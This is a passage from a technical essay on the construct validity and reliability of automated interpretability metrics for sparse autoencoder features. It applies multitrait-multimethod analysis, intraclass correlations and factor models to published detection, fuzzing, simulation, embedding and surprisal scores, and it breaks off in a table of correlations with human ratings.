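1. The same-trait correlations should be significantly different from zero and large enough to be worth pursuing. This is the evidence for convergent validity.
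2. Each same-trait correlation should be higher than the correlations that its two measures have with measures sharing neither trait nor method.
3. It should also be higher than the correlations that its two measures have with other traits measured by the same method.
4. The traits should show the same pattern of correlations with one another whichever methods are involved.

Criteria 2 to 4 concern discriminant validity. In the design above, criteria 2 and 3 each require four comparisons per trait, or 12 in total. Campbell and Fiske found that published measures often failed criterion 2, even though they remarked that it might seem too obvious to state. In one of their better data sets, people's self-ratings of assertiveness correlated at 0.46 with teammates' ratings of their assertiveness, and at 0.48 with teammates' ratings of their talkativeness.

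Criterion 4 is weak in a study with only three traits. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, describe an index for it, calculated by listing the correlations among the traits for each method and then correlating the lists. With three traits, each list has three numbers, so the lists could easily agree by chance.

Three invented results show how the other criteria work. For simplicity, every correlation of the same kind has the same value.

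| | One construct | Distinct traits | Method-dominated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same trait only (3 correlations) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Same method only (6) | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Neither (6) | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Criterion 1 | Met | Met | Met, but weakly |
| Criterion 2 | Not met | Met | Met |
| Criterion 3 | Not met | Met | Not met |

In the distinct-traits matrix, the best predictor of an explanation's passage score is the other passage measure. The method still has some influence, since measures of different traits correlate at 0.35 when they share a method and 0.20 when they don't. Campbell and Fiske treated such a gap as a sign of method variance, provided the measures are about equally reliable. Sharing a method raises the correlation by 0.15 in this matrix, while sharing a trait raises it by 0.40. In the method-dominated matrix, sharing a method raises it by 0.45 and sharing a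 trait by only 0.10, so the three judged scores mostly reflect how the judge responds to an explanation. Factor models separate trait and method effects more carefully.

A researcher who ran only the three judged measures would see correlations of 0.60 in the one-construct case and 0.65 in the method-dominated case, and both would look like good agreement between metrics. The researcher would need the direct measures to see that the agreement in the second case disappears when no judge is used.

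The one-construct matrix seems to show that all six measures capture a single property, but it doesn't identify that property. Campbell and Fiske faced this problem with a test of mechanical and electrical knowledge that used both verbal and pictorial questions. By one estimate, 61% of the systematic variance came from a general factor common to all four scores. This factor could have been general workshop experience, or conscientiousness in taking tests and familiarity with multiple-choice questions. They considered it uninterpretable until someone added methods that differed more and traits that were more independent. With SAE features, a general factor might mean that some explanations are better overall, that some features are easy to explain, or that some topics are easy for language models.

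Real correlations will scatter around these values. With 124 units, the number of people in the assertiveness data, a correlation of about 0.25 has a standard error of roughly 0.08, so a gap between 0.30 and 0.20 could easily be chance. With 1,000 features, the standard error is about 0.03. Unreliable scores lower correlations however many features there are, and a researcher has to estimate each score's reliability to correct for this.

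### Precedents in AI evaluation

Researchers have already used the multitrait-multimethod approach on two other kinds of AI measurement. *Evaluation Metrics* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applied it to metrics for generated text, as part of a framework called MetricEval that covers both reliability and validity. The case study used 1,700 news article summaries written by 17 models. Three experts, treated as the three methods, had rated each summary from 1 to 5 on four traits: coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance.

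Different experts' ratings of the same quality correlated at 0.40 to 0.81. The experts mostly distinguished the four qualities, except for coherence and relevance. A single expert's ratings of these two correlated at 0.65 to 0.71, nearly as high as the correlations between different experts' ratings of coherence (0.69 to 0.81). Xiao and colleagues suggest that the experts may have been rating one underlying characteristic under two names, and recommend reviewing the definitions and the instructions to raters.

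Their second matrix is closer to the situation in interpretability, because language models did some of the rating. It compares the combined expert ratings with G-Eval, a metric in which a language model rates each quality using a separate prompt. They ran G-Eval with GPT-3.5 and with GPT-4. For the experts and GPT-4, the averages are:

| Correlation | Average |
|---|---|
| Same quality, experts and GPT-4 | 0.68 |
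| Different qualities, both rated by GPT-4 | 0.71 |
| Different qualities, experts and GPT-4 | 0.63 |
| Different qualities, both rated by the experts | 0.52 |

The first three averages resemble the one-construct matrix. GPT-4's coherence score correlated more strongly with the experts' ratings of fluency and relevance (0.75 for both) than with their coherence ratings (0.65). With only 17 models as the units, that single difference could be chance, but the experts' lower average of 0.52 suggests that the qualities differed more than GPT-4's ratings show. Prompting GPT-4 separately for each quality did not ensure that it measured them separately. The same could happen with a scorer that has one prompt for detection and another for fuzzing.

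In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) used the scores of 53 language models to study 56 benchmarks of AI capability and safety. They could not use a fully crossed design because the benchmarks already existed and nobody had varied their methods systematically. Instead, they labelled each benchmark with one of 11 concepts, such as reasoning, knowledge, bias or refusal. After excluding eight benchmarks that did not rank the models usefully, they checked whether rankings agreed more within a concept than between concepts.

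Safety benchmarks often failed on convergence. For refusal, safety detection and bias, many correlations between benchmarks with the same label were near or below zero. Capability benchmarks converged well but failed on discrimination, since reasoning and knowledge benchmarks correlated about as strongly across the two categories as within them. Benchmarks for refusing harmful requests did separate clearly from benchmarks for not refusing harmless ones, because models that scored higher on the first tended to score lower on the second.

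Desai and colleagues also looked for method variance in two subsets that came closer to a crossed design. In the first, scores for gender bias and racial bias from the same benchmark correlated more strongly than scores for the same kind of bias from different benchmarks, which is the pattern expected when method dominates. In the second, which contained the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, they tested whether a shared concept or a shared score format better predicted the correlation between two benchmarks. With three formats (multiple choice, free answers checked by exact match, and free answers rated by a language model), the coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they distinguished only between benchmarks with a language-model judge and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and concept had no positive effect.

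That last result is a concern for interpretability, where most scores depend on such a judge. It is not conclusive, because the judge seems to have rated mainly refusal benchmarks while the reasoning benchmarks used exact matching, so the scoring format partly coincided with the concept being measured. The best evidence that concept alone doesn't explain the result is a multiple-choice refusal benchmark, which grouped with other multiple-choice benchmarks and not with the judged refusal benchmarks. A crossed design would have included many such cases.

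The approach can also identify mislabeled measures. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ, a widely used benchmark for social bias, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. The average difference was 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). One BBQ item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the question can't be answered, and a model may miss this through prejudice or poor reasoning.

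### Units, explanations and test items

The units in both precedents were language models. In a study of interpretability metrics, they could be features, explanations or whole SAEs, and the choice changes what the correlations mean.

Whole SAEs are a reasonable unit if the aim is to choose between SAE designs. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compares SAEs this way, using a detection-style score from the benchmark suite SAEBench. But metrics can agree across SAEs for reasons that have little to do with individual explanations. When Puri and colleagues went from an SAE with about 16,000 features to one with about 65,000, average clarity fell from 0.57 to 0.46, responsiveness from 0.78 to 0.71, purity from 0.69 to 0.66 and faithfulness from 0.17 to 0.15. These four measures would probably correlate across SAEs of different sizes even if they were unrelated among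 the features of any single SAE. Averages also lose information. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) argues that the usual aggregate scores often cannot show whether an SAE has learned complex features.

Using features as the unit, with one explanation for each, provides plenty of data, but easy features raise all the correlations. A feature that responds to a single rare word, for example, will probably score well on every measure. That inflation is acceptable if the scores are for identifying which features people can understand. If they are for identifying the best explanation of a given feature, the researcher should collect several explanations per feature and correlate the scores after subtracting each feature's average. A study with 300 features and four explanations of each could report both kinds of correlation.

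The choice of features also affects the correlations. Campbell and Fiske warned that correlations shrink when the units vary little on a trait, and that the matrix is especially misleading when this affects some traits more than others. Explanations that an agent has revised until they pass a threshold, like those of Liu and colleagues, would therefore be a poor sample. So would features chosen for high detection scores, because choosing them this way would reduce variation in the passage trait more than in the effect trait.

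Every cell should use the same explanation, or differences between explanations will look like differences between traits. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that explanations written from activating passages usually did better on the input test, while those written from changes in the output did better on the output test.

However, effect measures may be unable to distinguish between explanations that cover only the input side. In Puri and colleagues' experiments, average faithfulness was about 0.17 for SAE features in one layer of Gemma 2 2B and 0.01 for neurons in that model. When nearly all scores are close to zero, their correlations with anything else will be weak. One solution is to join an input-side and an output-side description into a single text and use the whole text in every cell. Such combined explanations did well on both of Gur-Arieh and colleagues' tests. The results would then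 apply to combined explanations and not to the input-side ones that most pipelines produce.

Each cell should use different test items, because two scores from the same passages are both affected by any peculiarities of those passages. Campbell and Fiske made this point about a personality inventory that counted the same answers towards several traits, and advised using each item for only one trait. By that standard, responsiveness and purity do not count as separate measures in this design, because they come from the same rated passages.

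The judge should also assess each trait in a separate prompt. In an example from Campbell and Fiske, observers rated people's popularity and expansiveness (here, a reputation for liking many others) in one task. The two ratings correlated at 0.84 in one setting and 0.73 in another. When the measures came from separate tasks completed by the group members themselves, the correlations were 0.47 and 0.32.

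Rare features may have too few activating passages to supply fresh items. If the explainer needs 40 activating passages and detection and fuzzing need 100 each, a feature has to be active in at least 240 passages. In the 10 million tokens that Paulo and colleagues used, about 30% of the features in a 131,000-feature SAE were active no more than 200 times. Excluding these features would restrict the sample to common ones, so it is better to use a larger or more suitable body of text. The share fell to 15% with text closer to the SAE's training data.

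### Interpretability as an index

All of this assumes that measures of one property should agree, but some useful scores combine measures that don't have to. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies. It adds up five signs, including heart rate and breathing, that need not correlate with one another. Psychologists call a construct reflective if it is the common cause of its indicators, as anxiety is supposed to cause both worried answers and sweating palms, so those indicators should correlate. A composite construct is made up of its indicators, which need not correlate.

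Interpretability could be a composite. A person may want an explanation that is right about passages, tokens and effects without believing that one underlying quality produces all three. In the system built by Liu and colleagues, an explanation succeeds only if the input side, the output side and the account of how they are connected each pass their own threshold. This makes the result an index by definition, so low correlations among its parts would not be a defect, just as a score of newborn health is not flawed because a baby can have a good heart rate and poor breathing.

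The objection holds for the correlations between traits, so the distinct-traits matrix does not count against interpretability metrics. Researchers would just have to report three scores, or combine them with weights that suit a particular use. Someone who wants to steer a model's output would give most weight to the effect, while someone searching for texts on a topic might need only the passage score.

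But even if the objection is right, two measures of the same part should correlate strongly. Two nurses who count a baby's heartbeats should get about the same number, even if heart rate has nothing to do with breathing. Likewise, the judged and direct measures of the passage trait should agree whether or not the passage, token and effect traits are related. If the two measures correlate at only 0.30, as in the method-dominated matrix, calling interpretability an index doesn't solve the problem, because it isn't clear what goes into the index.

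The parts can themselves be composites. To be right about passages, an explanation has to cover the texts that activate the feature and exclude those that don't, and a broad explanation can do the first well and the second badly. Liu and colleagues measure the two separately and combine them with a harmonic mean, which is low if either is low. If the direct passage measure used near misses and the detection test used random passages, the two measures would weight exclusion differently and could disagree for that reason alone. Both therefore need comparison texts of similar difficulty.

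## Measuring reliability before comparing metrics

If detection and fuzzing scores correlate at only 0.2, the two metrics may measure different properties, or they may measure the same property with enough noise to lower the correlation. A researcher who doesn't know how reliable the scores are can't tell these cases apart, and may mistake random error for evidence of discriminant validity.

### The ceiling on a correlation

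The standard model treats an observed score as a stable part plus a random error. The reliability R is the share of the score's variance that comes from the stable part. If the errors of two scores have nothing to do with each other, they add to the variance of each score but not to the covariance. The correlation to expect between the scores is therefore

r = ρ × √(R₁ × R₂)

where ρ is the correlation between the stable parts. Since ρ cannot exceed 1, the ceiling on r is √(R₁ × R₂). With reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, for example, two scores of exactly the same property would correlate at about 0.45.

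To estimate reliability, a researcher scores the same features several times, changes only something that should not matter, and computes the intraclass correlation (ICC):

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

The variance within features is how much repeated scores of the same feature differ. An ICC of 1 means every feature gets the same score each time, and an ICC of 0 means a feature's score on one run does not help predict its score on the next.

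### ICCs for four metrics

Van der Ben and colleagues estimated ICCs for simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity in July 2026. They used one SAE for Pythia-160M, a small research model, and one for Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model about 50 times as large. Each experiment aimed for about 250 active features and changed one choice in the pipeline:

- **Corpus:** the Pile (the mixed text on which both SAEs were trained), C4 (web text), Wikipedia or GitHub code.
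- **Draw:** five random selections of passages for each feature.
- **Explainer:** Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini.
- **Paraphrase:** the original explanation and three rewordings, all scored on the same passages.

Each draw was a random sample of 10 passages from the 100 that activated the feature most. The explainer wrote a new explanation for every draw, so both the passages and the explanation varied between draws. Gemini Flash was the scorer throughout.

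| What changed | Model | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw | Pythia | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Draw | Apertus | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| Corpus | Pythia | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Corpus | Apertus | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Explainer | Pythia | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Explainer | Apertus | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | Pythia | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
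| Paraphrase | Apertus | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.85 |

The guideline used here rates an ICC below 0.5 as poor and one of 0.75 or more as good. Rewording barely changes simulation and detection scores, but every metric's ICC is below 0.5 when the draw or the corpus changes. Fuzzing's ICC is below 0.5 in every row.

Van der Ben and colleagues also checked whether the ten highest-scoring features stayed the same. They divided the overlap between two top-ten lists by the overlap expected from random lists, and called the ratio lift. For detection on Pythia, the lift was 43 across paraphrases, so about nine of the ten features stayed on the list. Across draws it was 2.1, or about one feature in ten. For simulation, the lift across draws was at chance level on both models (0.8 and 1.0). Someone who picks the ten best-explained features to study would get mostly different features with another draw.

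Finally, they compared the pipeline choices with the choice among three SAE designs. The table gives each choice's share of the variance in percent.

| Metric | Model | Corpus | Draw | Explainer | Paraphrase | SAE design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Pythia | 38 | 50 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Detection | Pythia | 60 | 20 | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| Fuzzing | Pythia | 48 | 11 | 11 | 29 | 0 |
| Purity | Pythia | 24 | 63 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
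| Simulation | Apertus | 39 | 47 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Detection | Apertus | 46 | 17 | 9 | 13 | 15 |
| Fuzzing | Apertus | 29 | 8 | 6 | 57 | 0 |
| Purity | Apertus | 23 | 62 | 9 | 5 | 1 |

SAE design never accounts for more than 15%, so a difference between two published SAEs could easily come from their pipelines. The shares in each row add up to about 100% but exclude differences between features, so they don't show how large these effects are relative to those differences. The ICCs are more useful for that.

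### Why the draw matters so much

Much of the instability probably comes from short tests. With 20 passages in a detection test, one changed answer moves the score by 0.05. In the Pythia draws, the standard deviation of detection scores across features was 0.05 to 0.06, so a single answer could move a feature from the average to well above it. Fuzzing scores averaged 0.54, barely above chance (0.5), which leaves little room for stable differences.

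One of their examples also suggests that the scores vary because of the passages rather than the explanations. A Pythia feature for algebra got nearly the same explanation in all five draws, and the printed wording was identical in three of them, yet its simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73.

Rare features may have reduced reliability further. On the Pile, only 143 of 258 active Pythia features had at least ten activating passages. For the rest, a full pool of 100 would have to include passages that barely activate the feature or don't activate it at all.

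The average simulation score over all 239 features also varied widely across the five Pythia draws, at 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12. If the passages had been drawn independently for each feature, these averages should have differed by only a few hundredths. The Apertus averages rise and fall in the same order, so something common to all features must have changed with each draw, perhaps a shared random seed. The type of ICC used for draws counts this shared shift as error. Using the published standard deviations to remove it gives a simulation ICC of roughly 0.12 on Pythia and 0.04 on Apertus. Both are still very low, but the original negative values do not mean that features with high scores on one draw tend to score low on the next.

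An ICC also depends on how much the features in the sample differ. For detection on Pythia, the published figures imply a typical error of about 0.05 in both the draw and the paraphrase experiments. The ICC was 0.18 for draws and 0.82 for paraphrases because the features' scores were twice as spread out in the paraphrase experiment. It is therefore unclear whether rewording changes a detection score less than a new draw does, despite the higher ICC. Reporting the error in score units alongside the ICC would show that the errors are similar.

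Simulation can be much more reliable than these draws suggest. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) kept the explanation fixed for each of 49 features of GPT-2 small. The scorer, a commercial model called Jev that chooses among stated answers, predicted the activation of every token, whereas van der Ben and colleagues' test used one number per text. Chen split the test passages into halves to check how consistently they ranked the features. The ceilings were 0.925 for one set of passages and 0.888 for another, and the scores from the two sets correlated at 0.73.

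A test that ranks features reliably may not rank explanations of the same feature reliably. Most of Chen's features had two explanations. The top-ranked explanation differed between two halves of the same set of passages for 25% of features with one set and 31% with the other, when random choice would give about 52%. A study that compares explanations of the same feature needs a reliability estimate for that comparison.

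### What low reliability does to correlations

Suppose a researcher takes detection scores from one Pythia draw and fuzzing scores from another. The ceiling on their correlation is

√(0.178 × 0.349) = 0.25

The reliability of two metrics limits how strongly their scores can correlate. This ceiling is about 0.25 on Pythia and 0.11 on Apertus. A correlation of 0.20 on Pythia would be close to the highest possible value, although it looks like evidence that the metrics measure two different properties. Dividing 0.20 by the ceiling gives 0.80, an estimate of the correlation between the stable parts of the scores. This correction becomes erratic when reliability is low and can give values above 1, so it is better to make the scores more reliable first.

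Averaging repeated scores is the simplest way to do that. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average of k repeats from the reliability R of one:

Rₖ = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

On Pythia, averaging ten draws raises the reliability of detection scores from 0.18 to 0.68. The 95% confidence interval for the single-draw ICC is 0.13 to 0.23, which corresponds to about 0.59 to 0.75 for the average. The reliability of fuzzing scores rises from 0.35 to 0.84, and the maximum correlation that could be observed between the two metrics rises from 0.25 to 0.76. On Apertus, ten draws would raise the reliability of detection scores to only 0.43.

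Paulo and colleagues used 200 passages for a single detection test, as many as ten draws of 20 passages combined. For that reason alone, their scores are probably much more reliable than the score from one of these draws. Averaging ten draws is not equivalent to their test, though, because each draw has its own explanation. The average describes how well the feature can be explained rather than how good any one explanation is.

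Published correlations are often far above 0.25. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) reports 0.71 between fuzzing and detection across 56 features, and Paulo and colleagues also found stronger correlations across 800 explanations. Longer tests are one reason. Another is that researchers usually apply both metrics to the same explanation, and often to the same passages, so the errors are no longer independent. If e is the correlation between the errors, the formula becomes

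r = ρ√(R₁R₂) + e√((1 − R₁)(1 − R₂))

With the Pythia reliabilities, ρ = 1 and e = 0.63 would give a correlation of 0.71. Nearly two thirds of that correlation would come from shared errors. It would fall to 0.25 if each metric had its own draw.

A shared explanation counts as a source of error only if the researcher wants to know how interpretable the feature is. If a new draw produces a worse explanation, lower scores on both metrics are correct for that explanation. A study of explanations should therefore estimate reliability by keeping the explanation fixed and changing the passages. Van der Ben and colleagues' draws change both, so 0.25 is probably too low a ceiling for such a study.

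### Why averages over a whole SAE are more stable

Average detection scores on Pythia stayed between 0.611 and 0.629 across the five draws, despite the ICC of 0.18. An average can be reliable even when the scores for individual features are not, because independent errors largely cancel out. An error of 0.05 per feature becomes about 0.003 in the average of 239 features.

Errors that all features share do not cancel out, which is why the simulation averages moved so much. The choice of passages can also shift all the scores together. Detection on Pythia averaged 0.655 when the test used each feature's top ten passages from the Pile and about 0.62 when it drew from the top 100. That difference is larger than the spread across the three SAE designs, which averaged 0.657, 0.658 and 0.678.

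The Apertus results show how misleading an average detection score can be. In the comparison of designs, the main SAE averaged 0.700, compared with 0.619 and 0.618 for the other two. The same SAE averaged 0.617 in the explainer experiment, which used nominally the same corpus, explainer and scorer. Scores were about three times as spread out in the comparison of designs, so the two experiments may have included different kinds of features. A stable average is good evidence about an SAE only if the researcher selects features and passages the same way for every SAE.

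### When a change of corpus is informative

A feature's score should not change when new passages are drawn from the same corpus, though it sometimes should when the corpus itself changes. One Pythia feature received the explanation "Specific bacterial species, often in the context of infection" on the Pile (simulation score 0.87) and an explanation about computer viruses on GitHub code (0.79). The feature may respond to infection in both senses, in which case each explanation is right for its corpus but describes only part of the feature. Another feature scored 0.81 on the Pile but only 0.44 on Wikipedia, where its explanation changed from products and services to disclosures and directives. These changes could reflect a real difference in what the feature responds to or just an unlucky set of passages.

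Van der Ben and colleagues argue that specialisation can't be the whole explanation, because scores also disagree between the Pile and C4, which both contain general web text. This is plausible, but changing the corpus also changes the passages drawn, so every comparison between corpora includes sampling noise. Separating this noise from real differences between corpora requires at least two draws from each corpus. Suppose scores correlate at 0.6 between draws within each corpus and at 0.55 between corpora. Dividing 0.55 by 0.6, the ceiling set by sampling noise, gives 0.92, so nearly all of the disagreement is noise. If the correlation between corpora were 0.2, the corrected value would be 0.33, and many features would really be easier to explain in one corpus than in the other.

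A second check is to test the explanation from one corpus on the other. The explanation about bacteria should fail on code about computer viruses, however many passages the researcher uses. Researchers should also report which features drop out of the comparison. Only 190 of the 258 Pythia features were active in all four corpora, and the other 68 probably include the most specialised ones.

### Agreement between scorers

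Because van der Ben and colleagues used one scorer, their ICCs don't measure how much the scorer matters. In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared two scorers, GPT-5-mini and the larger GPT-5, on a detection-style test with 128 features from each of five types of SAE. The two models' scores correlated at 0.81 to 0.94, depending on the SAE type, and their averages differed by less than 0.01. These correlations are similar to the agreement of 0.87 between the two researchers who independently rated 40 interpretations for Liu and colleagues.

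Both scorers come from one developer, so their agreement may overstate how well scorers agree in general. Jin and colleagues also had three people repeat the explaining and scoring for 30 features. The people's predictions matched GPT-5-mini's 97.3% of the time, but the correlation between their scores averaged only 0.74 and ranged from 0.63 to 0.86. When most answers are easy, a high match rate can hide disagreement about which features score better.

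The way a model is run can matter as much as the choice of model. In the stored fuzzing results that Chen analysed, Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 0.864 and Llama 3.1 70B averaged 0.812 on the same items. When Chen ran Llama locally on those items, it scored 0.861, so the original gap of 0.05 may not have reflected a difference in ability. Another replacement scorer, Gemma 3 27B, returned answers in an unusable format in 25% of calls, which left 386 of 500 features for comparison.

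Different scorers seem to agree with each other on the same passages much more than one scorer agrees with itself on new passages. The studies used different SAEs and tests, so the levels of agreement are not directly comparable. A high correlation between two scorers does not show that either would give similar scores on new passages, which can only be checked by repeating the test with them.

### A procedure for a study of metrics

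Van der Ben and colleagues propose a stability check: repeat the evaluation with one factor changed, and treat an ICC below 0.5 or a lift below 2 as a failure. The lift threshold is too lenient for choosing individual features, because with 240 features a lift of 2 means that two top-ten lists share fewer than one feature on average. And the ICC that matters for a correlation is that of the score the researcher will actually use, which may be an average of several repeats. A study that compares metrics could proceed as follows:

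1. **Choose the target.** To compare explanations, keep each explanation fixed and repeat the test with new passages. To find out how interpretable the features are, have the explainer write a new explanation each time as well.
2. **Run a pilot.** Score about 200 features five times on each metric. Five repeats of 239 features gave van der Ben and colleagues an interval of about ±0.05 around detection's ICC. Select passages independently for each feature, and do not reuse them across repeats or metrics.
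3. **Calculate the number of repeats.** To reach a reliability of 0.8, an average needs k = 4(1 − R)/R repeats. With the Pythia figures, that is 19 for detection and 8 for fuzzing. Longer tests should need fewer.
4. **Vary the scorer.** Rescore about 100 of the features on the same passages with a model from another developer.
5. **Vary the corpus.** Use at least two corpora with two draws in each, and test every explanation on both.
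6. **Report the results for each metric.** Give the ICC with its confidence interval, the typical error in score units, the average for each repeat, the number of passages, the model versions and the share of unusable answers. For each pair of metrics, give the raw correlation, the ceiling and the corrected correlation, and say whether the two metrics shared passages or explanations.

Repeat runs of the cheaper metrics are affordable. At the prices Paulo and colleagues listed, running the full detection test on 300 features ten times with Llama 3.1 70B would cost about $18.

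## Reading the published correlations between metrics

Paulo and colleagues published the correlations among five input-side scores for the same 800 explanations. The features come from four layers of Gemma 2 9B, each with its own SAE of 131,000 features. Every score used 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages. Llama 3.1 70B was the scorer for simulation, fuzzing and detection, and its base version supplied the probabilities for surprisal. A model with 400 million parameters produced the embeddings for the embedding score.

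The table gives the Spearman (rank-order) correlations. The Pearson correlations differ from them by 0.02 at most.

| | Simulation | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.75 | | | |
| Detection | 0.44 | 0.73 | | |
| Embedding | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.71 | |
| Surprisal | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.79 |

All ten correlations are positive, so explanations that do well on one metric tend to do well on the others. Either a single underlying quality or several related ones would produce this result.

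### Testing for one common factor

Paulo and colleagues did not fit a model to these correlations. The calculations that follow use their figures but are not part of their paper.

Suppose the quality of an explanation is the only thing the scores have in common. Each score then has a loading λ, which is its correlation with that quality, and the correlation between two scores is the product of their loadings:

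rᵢⱼ = λᵢ × λⱼ

There are three ways to split four scores into two pairs. If the model is right, multiplying the correlations of the two pairs gives the same number each time, because every product contains all four loadings once. For fuzzing, simulation, detection and embedding, the results are:

| Pairs | Product |
|---|---|
| Fuzzing–simulation and detection–embedding | 0.75 × 0.71 = 0.53 |
| Fuzzing–detection and simulation–embedding | 0.73 × 0.28 = 0.20 |
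| Fuzzing–embedding and detection–simulation | 0.41 × 0.44 = 0.18 |

One common factor does not fit the table. With 800 explanations, the sampling error in each product is only about 0.02, so chance cannot explain a gap of more than 0.3. Random noise in the scores cannot explain it either. Noise lowers a score's loading, but this reduces all three products in the same proportion because the loading appears in each of them.

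The obvious alternative is two factors. Simulation and fuzzing would measure whether an explanation is right about tokens, while detection, embedding and surprisal would measure whether it is right about passages. The two abilities could be correlated, but each score would reflect only one of them. Under this model, the squared loading of fuzzing is

λ² = r(fuzzing, simulation) × r(fuzzing, X) / r(simulation, X)

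where X is any of the passage scores. A squared loading is the share of a score's variance that comes from the factor, so it cannot be greater than 1. The formula gives 1.24 with detection as X, 1.10 with embedding and 1.50 with surprisal. The equivalent calculation for detection can use either of the other passage scores and either of the token scores, and its four results run from 1.12 to 1.82. Sampling error could account for the results nearest to 1, but all seven are too high.

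The metrics do not split cleanly into token scores and passage scores, because fuzzing (nominally a token score) and detection (nominally a passage score) each correlate too strongly with the other group to belong to only one.

### An order from tokens to topics

The correlations are easier to interpret when the metrics are ordered as simulation, fuzzing, detection, embedding and surprisal. Neighbours in this sequence correlate at 0.71 to 0.79, and the correlation falls without exception with each step further apart, down to 0.15 between simulation and surprisal. Psychologists call this pattern a simplex, and it suggests that each score reflects a mixture of abilities that changes gradually along the sequence.

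Simulation scores depend on finding the exact token, while embedding and surprisal scores depend mostly on whether a passage is about what the explanation describes. Fuzzing and detection are in between. A regression of fuzzing on simulation and detection, calculated from the correlations among the three, gives almost equal weights to simulation (0.53) and detection (0.50). Together they account for 76% of the variance in the fuzzing ranks, compared with 56% for simulation alone and 53% for detection alone.

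The explanation for the web-address feature did far better on fuzzing than on simulation. This shows why fuzzing is a mixed measure, because the scorer could answer from the kind of text alone.

Paulo and colleagues discuss two other features on which scores from opposite ends of the sequence disagree:

- **"Plus" as a conjunction.** The explanation mentions logical operators and conjunctions, including simple addition. Given a sentence about the cost of a unit "plus installation and construction costs", the scorer correctly predicted activation on "plus" and nowhere else. The simulation score was 0.73. The embedding score was 0.43, slightly below chance, because a sentence about construction costs does not resemble a description of conjunctions.
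- **Words of movement.** The explanation mentions verbs, prepositions and adverbs that connect clauses or indicate direction or progression. Most of the activating passages do mention motion, and the embedding score was 0.74. But the simulation score was only 0.04. In one passage, the scorer predicted activation on "waited" and on a later "to", and missed the real activation in "to close down".

Paulo and colleagues think their surprisal method needs improvement because it has the weakest correlations with the other scores. Noise alone can't explain the weak correlations, because a very noisy score could not correlate at 0.79 with the embedding score unless the two shared their errors. Surprisal seems to measure something fairly consistently, but what it measures has little to do with locating tokens.

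A researcher who can use only two of the three metrics that prompt a scorer for judgments would get the least overlap from simulation and detection. Paulo and colleagues instead recommend fuzzing and detection, mainly because simulation costs much more. Fuzzing and detection can still reveal explanations that are right about tokens but wrong about contexts, such as the one for linking verbs, though their rankings share more than half of their variance.

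### Shared passages and a shared scorer

Several of these correlations are between metrics that were computed with the same passages and scorer, which could have raised them. Chance in the selection of passages probably had little effect. In a related experiment by Paulo and colleagues, with more than 500 features, the middle half of the detection scores ran from 0.63 to 0.85, and the middle half of the fuzzing scores from 0.67 to 0.86. A test of 200 passages has a sampling error of about 0.03, which would account for about 4% of the variance in scores this spread out. Even if an unlucky set of passages affected both metrics identically, it would add only about 0.04 to their correlation.

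The shared scorer matters more in principle, because its mistakes don't average out over 200 passages. As a partial check, Paulo and colleagues replaced Llama with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the simulation scorer for 100 of the features and left the other scores as they were.

| Correlation of simulation with | Llama simulates | Claude simulates |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Detection | 0.31 | 0.38 |
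| Embedding | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Surprisal | 0.02 | 0.10 |

The correlation between simulation and fuzzing rose when Claude replaced Llama for simulation, presumably because Claude is better at the task and its scores contain less noise. If quirks of Llama had produced much of the agreement, the change of model should have weakened it. Llama and Claude may still have the same gaps in knowledge, which this comparison would not reveal.

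The main table also contains a rough version of Campbell and Fiske's comparison. Detection and embedding both concern whole passages, and they correlate at 0.71 despite using different scorers and procedures. Detection and simulation use the same scorer, but simulation concerns tokens, and the correlation is 0.44. In this case, whether the explanation has to be right about passages or tokens matters more than which scorer is used. The comparison with fuzzing is less favourable. Detection correlates with fuzzing at 0.73, slightly more than with embedding, but the two tests share a scorer, yes-or-no answers and five passages per prompt. It isn't possible to tell how much of the 0.73 comes from this shared format.

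A shared format can't fully explain the sequence, because four of the seven impossible loadings do not involve the correlation between fuzzing and detection. Assuming that Llama inflates the correlations among simulation, fuzzing and detection by an equal amount doesn't help either. Subtracting any such amount leaves the three products unequal, unless it is large enough to make a correlation negative.

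Two other choices probably raised the correlations. The 800 explanations come from four layers, and Paulo and colleagues found that early layers have lower scores. Differences between layers therefore raise the correlations even if the metrics disagree within each layer. The non-activating passages were also chosen at random. Paulo and colleagues point out that such passages seldom contain the token a feature responds to, so they can't show whether the feature responds to that token everywhere or only in some contexts. An explanation that names the right token but ignores the context can do well on both fuzzing and detection. Harder passages, with the same token in the wrong context, would probably make the two scores diverge.

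### Agreement with human ratings

Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate 81 explanations against 700 passages, at least five for each explanation. The scale had four points, from "Explanation not related to the text" to "Explanation describes the activation of the tokens". The average rating of each explanation had the following Spearman correlations with the automated scores:

| Score | Correlation with human ratings |
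|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 |
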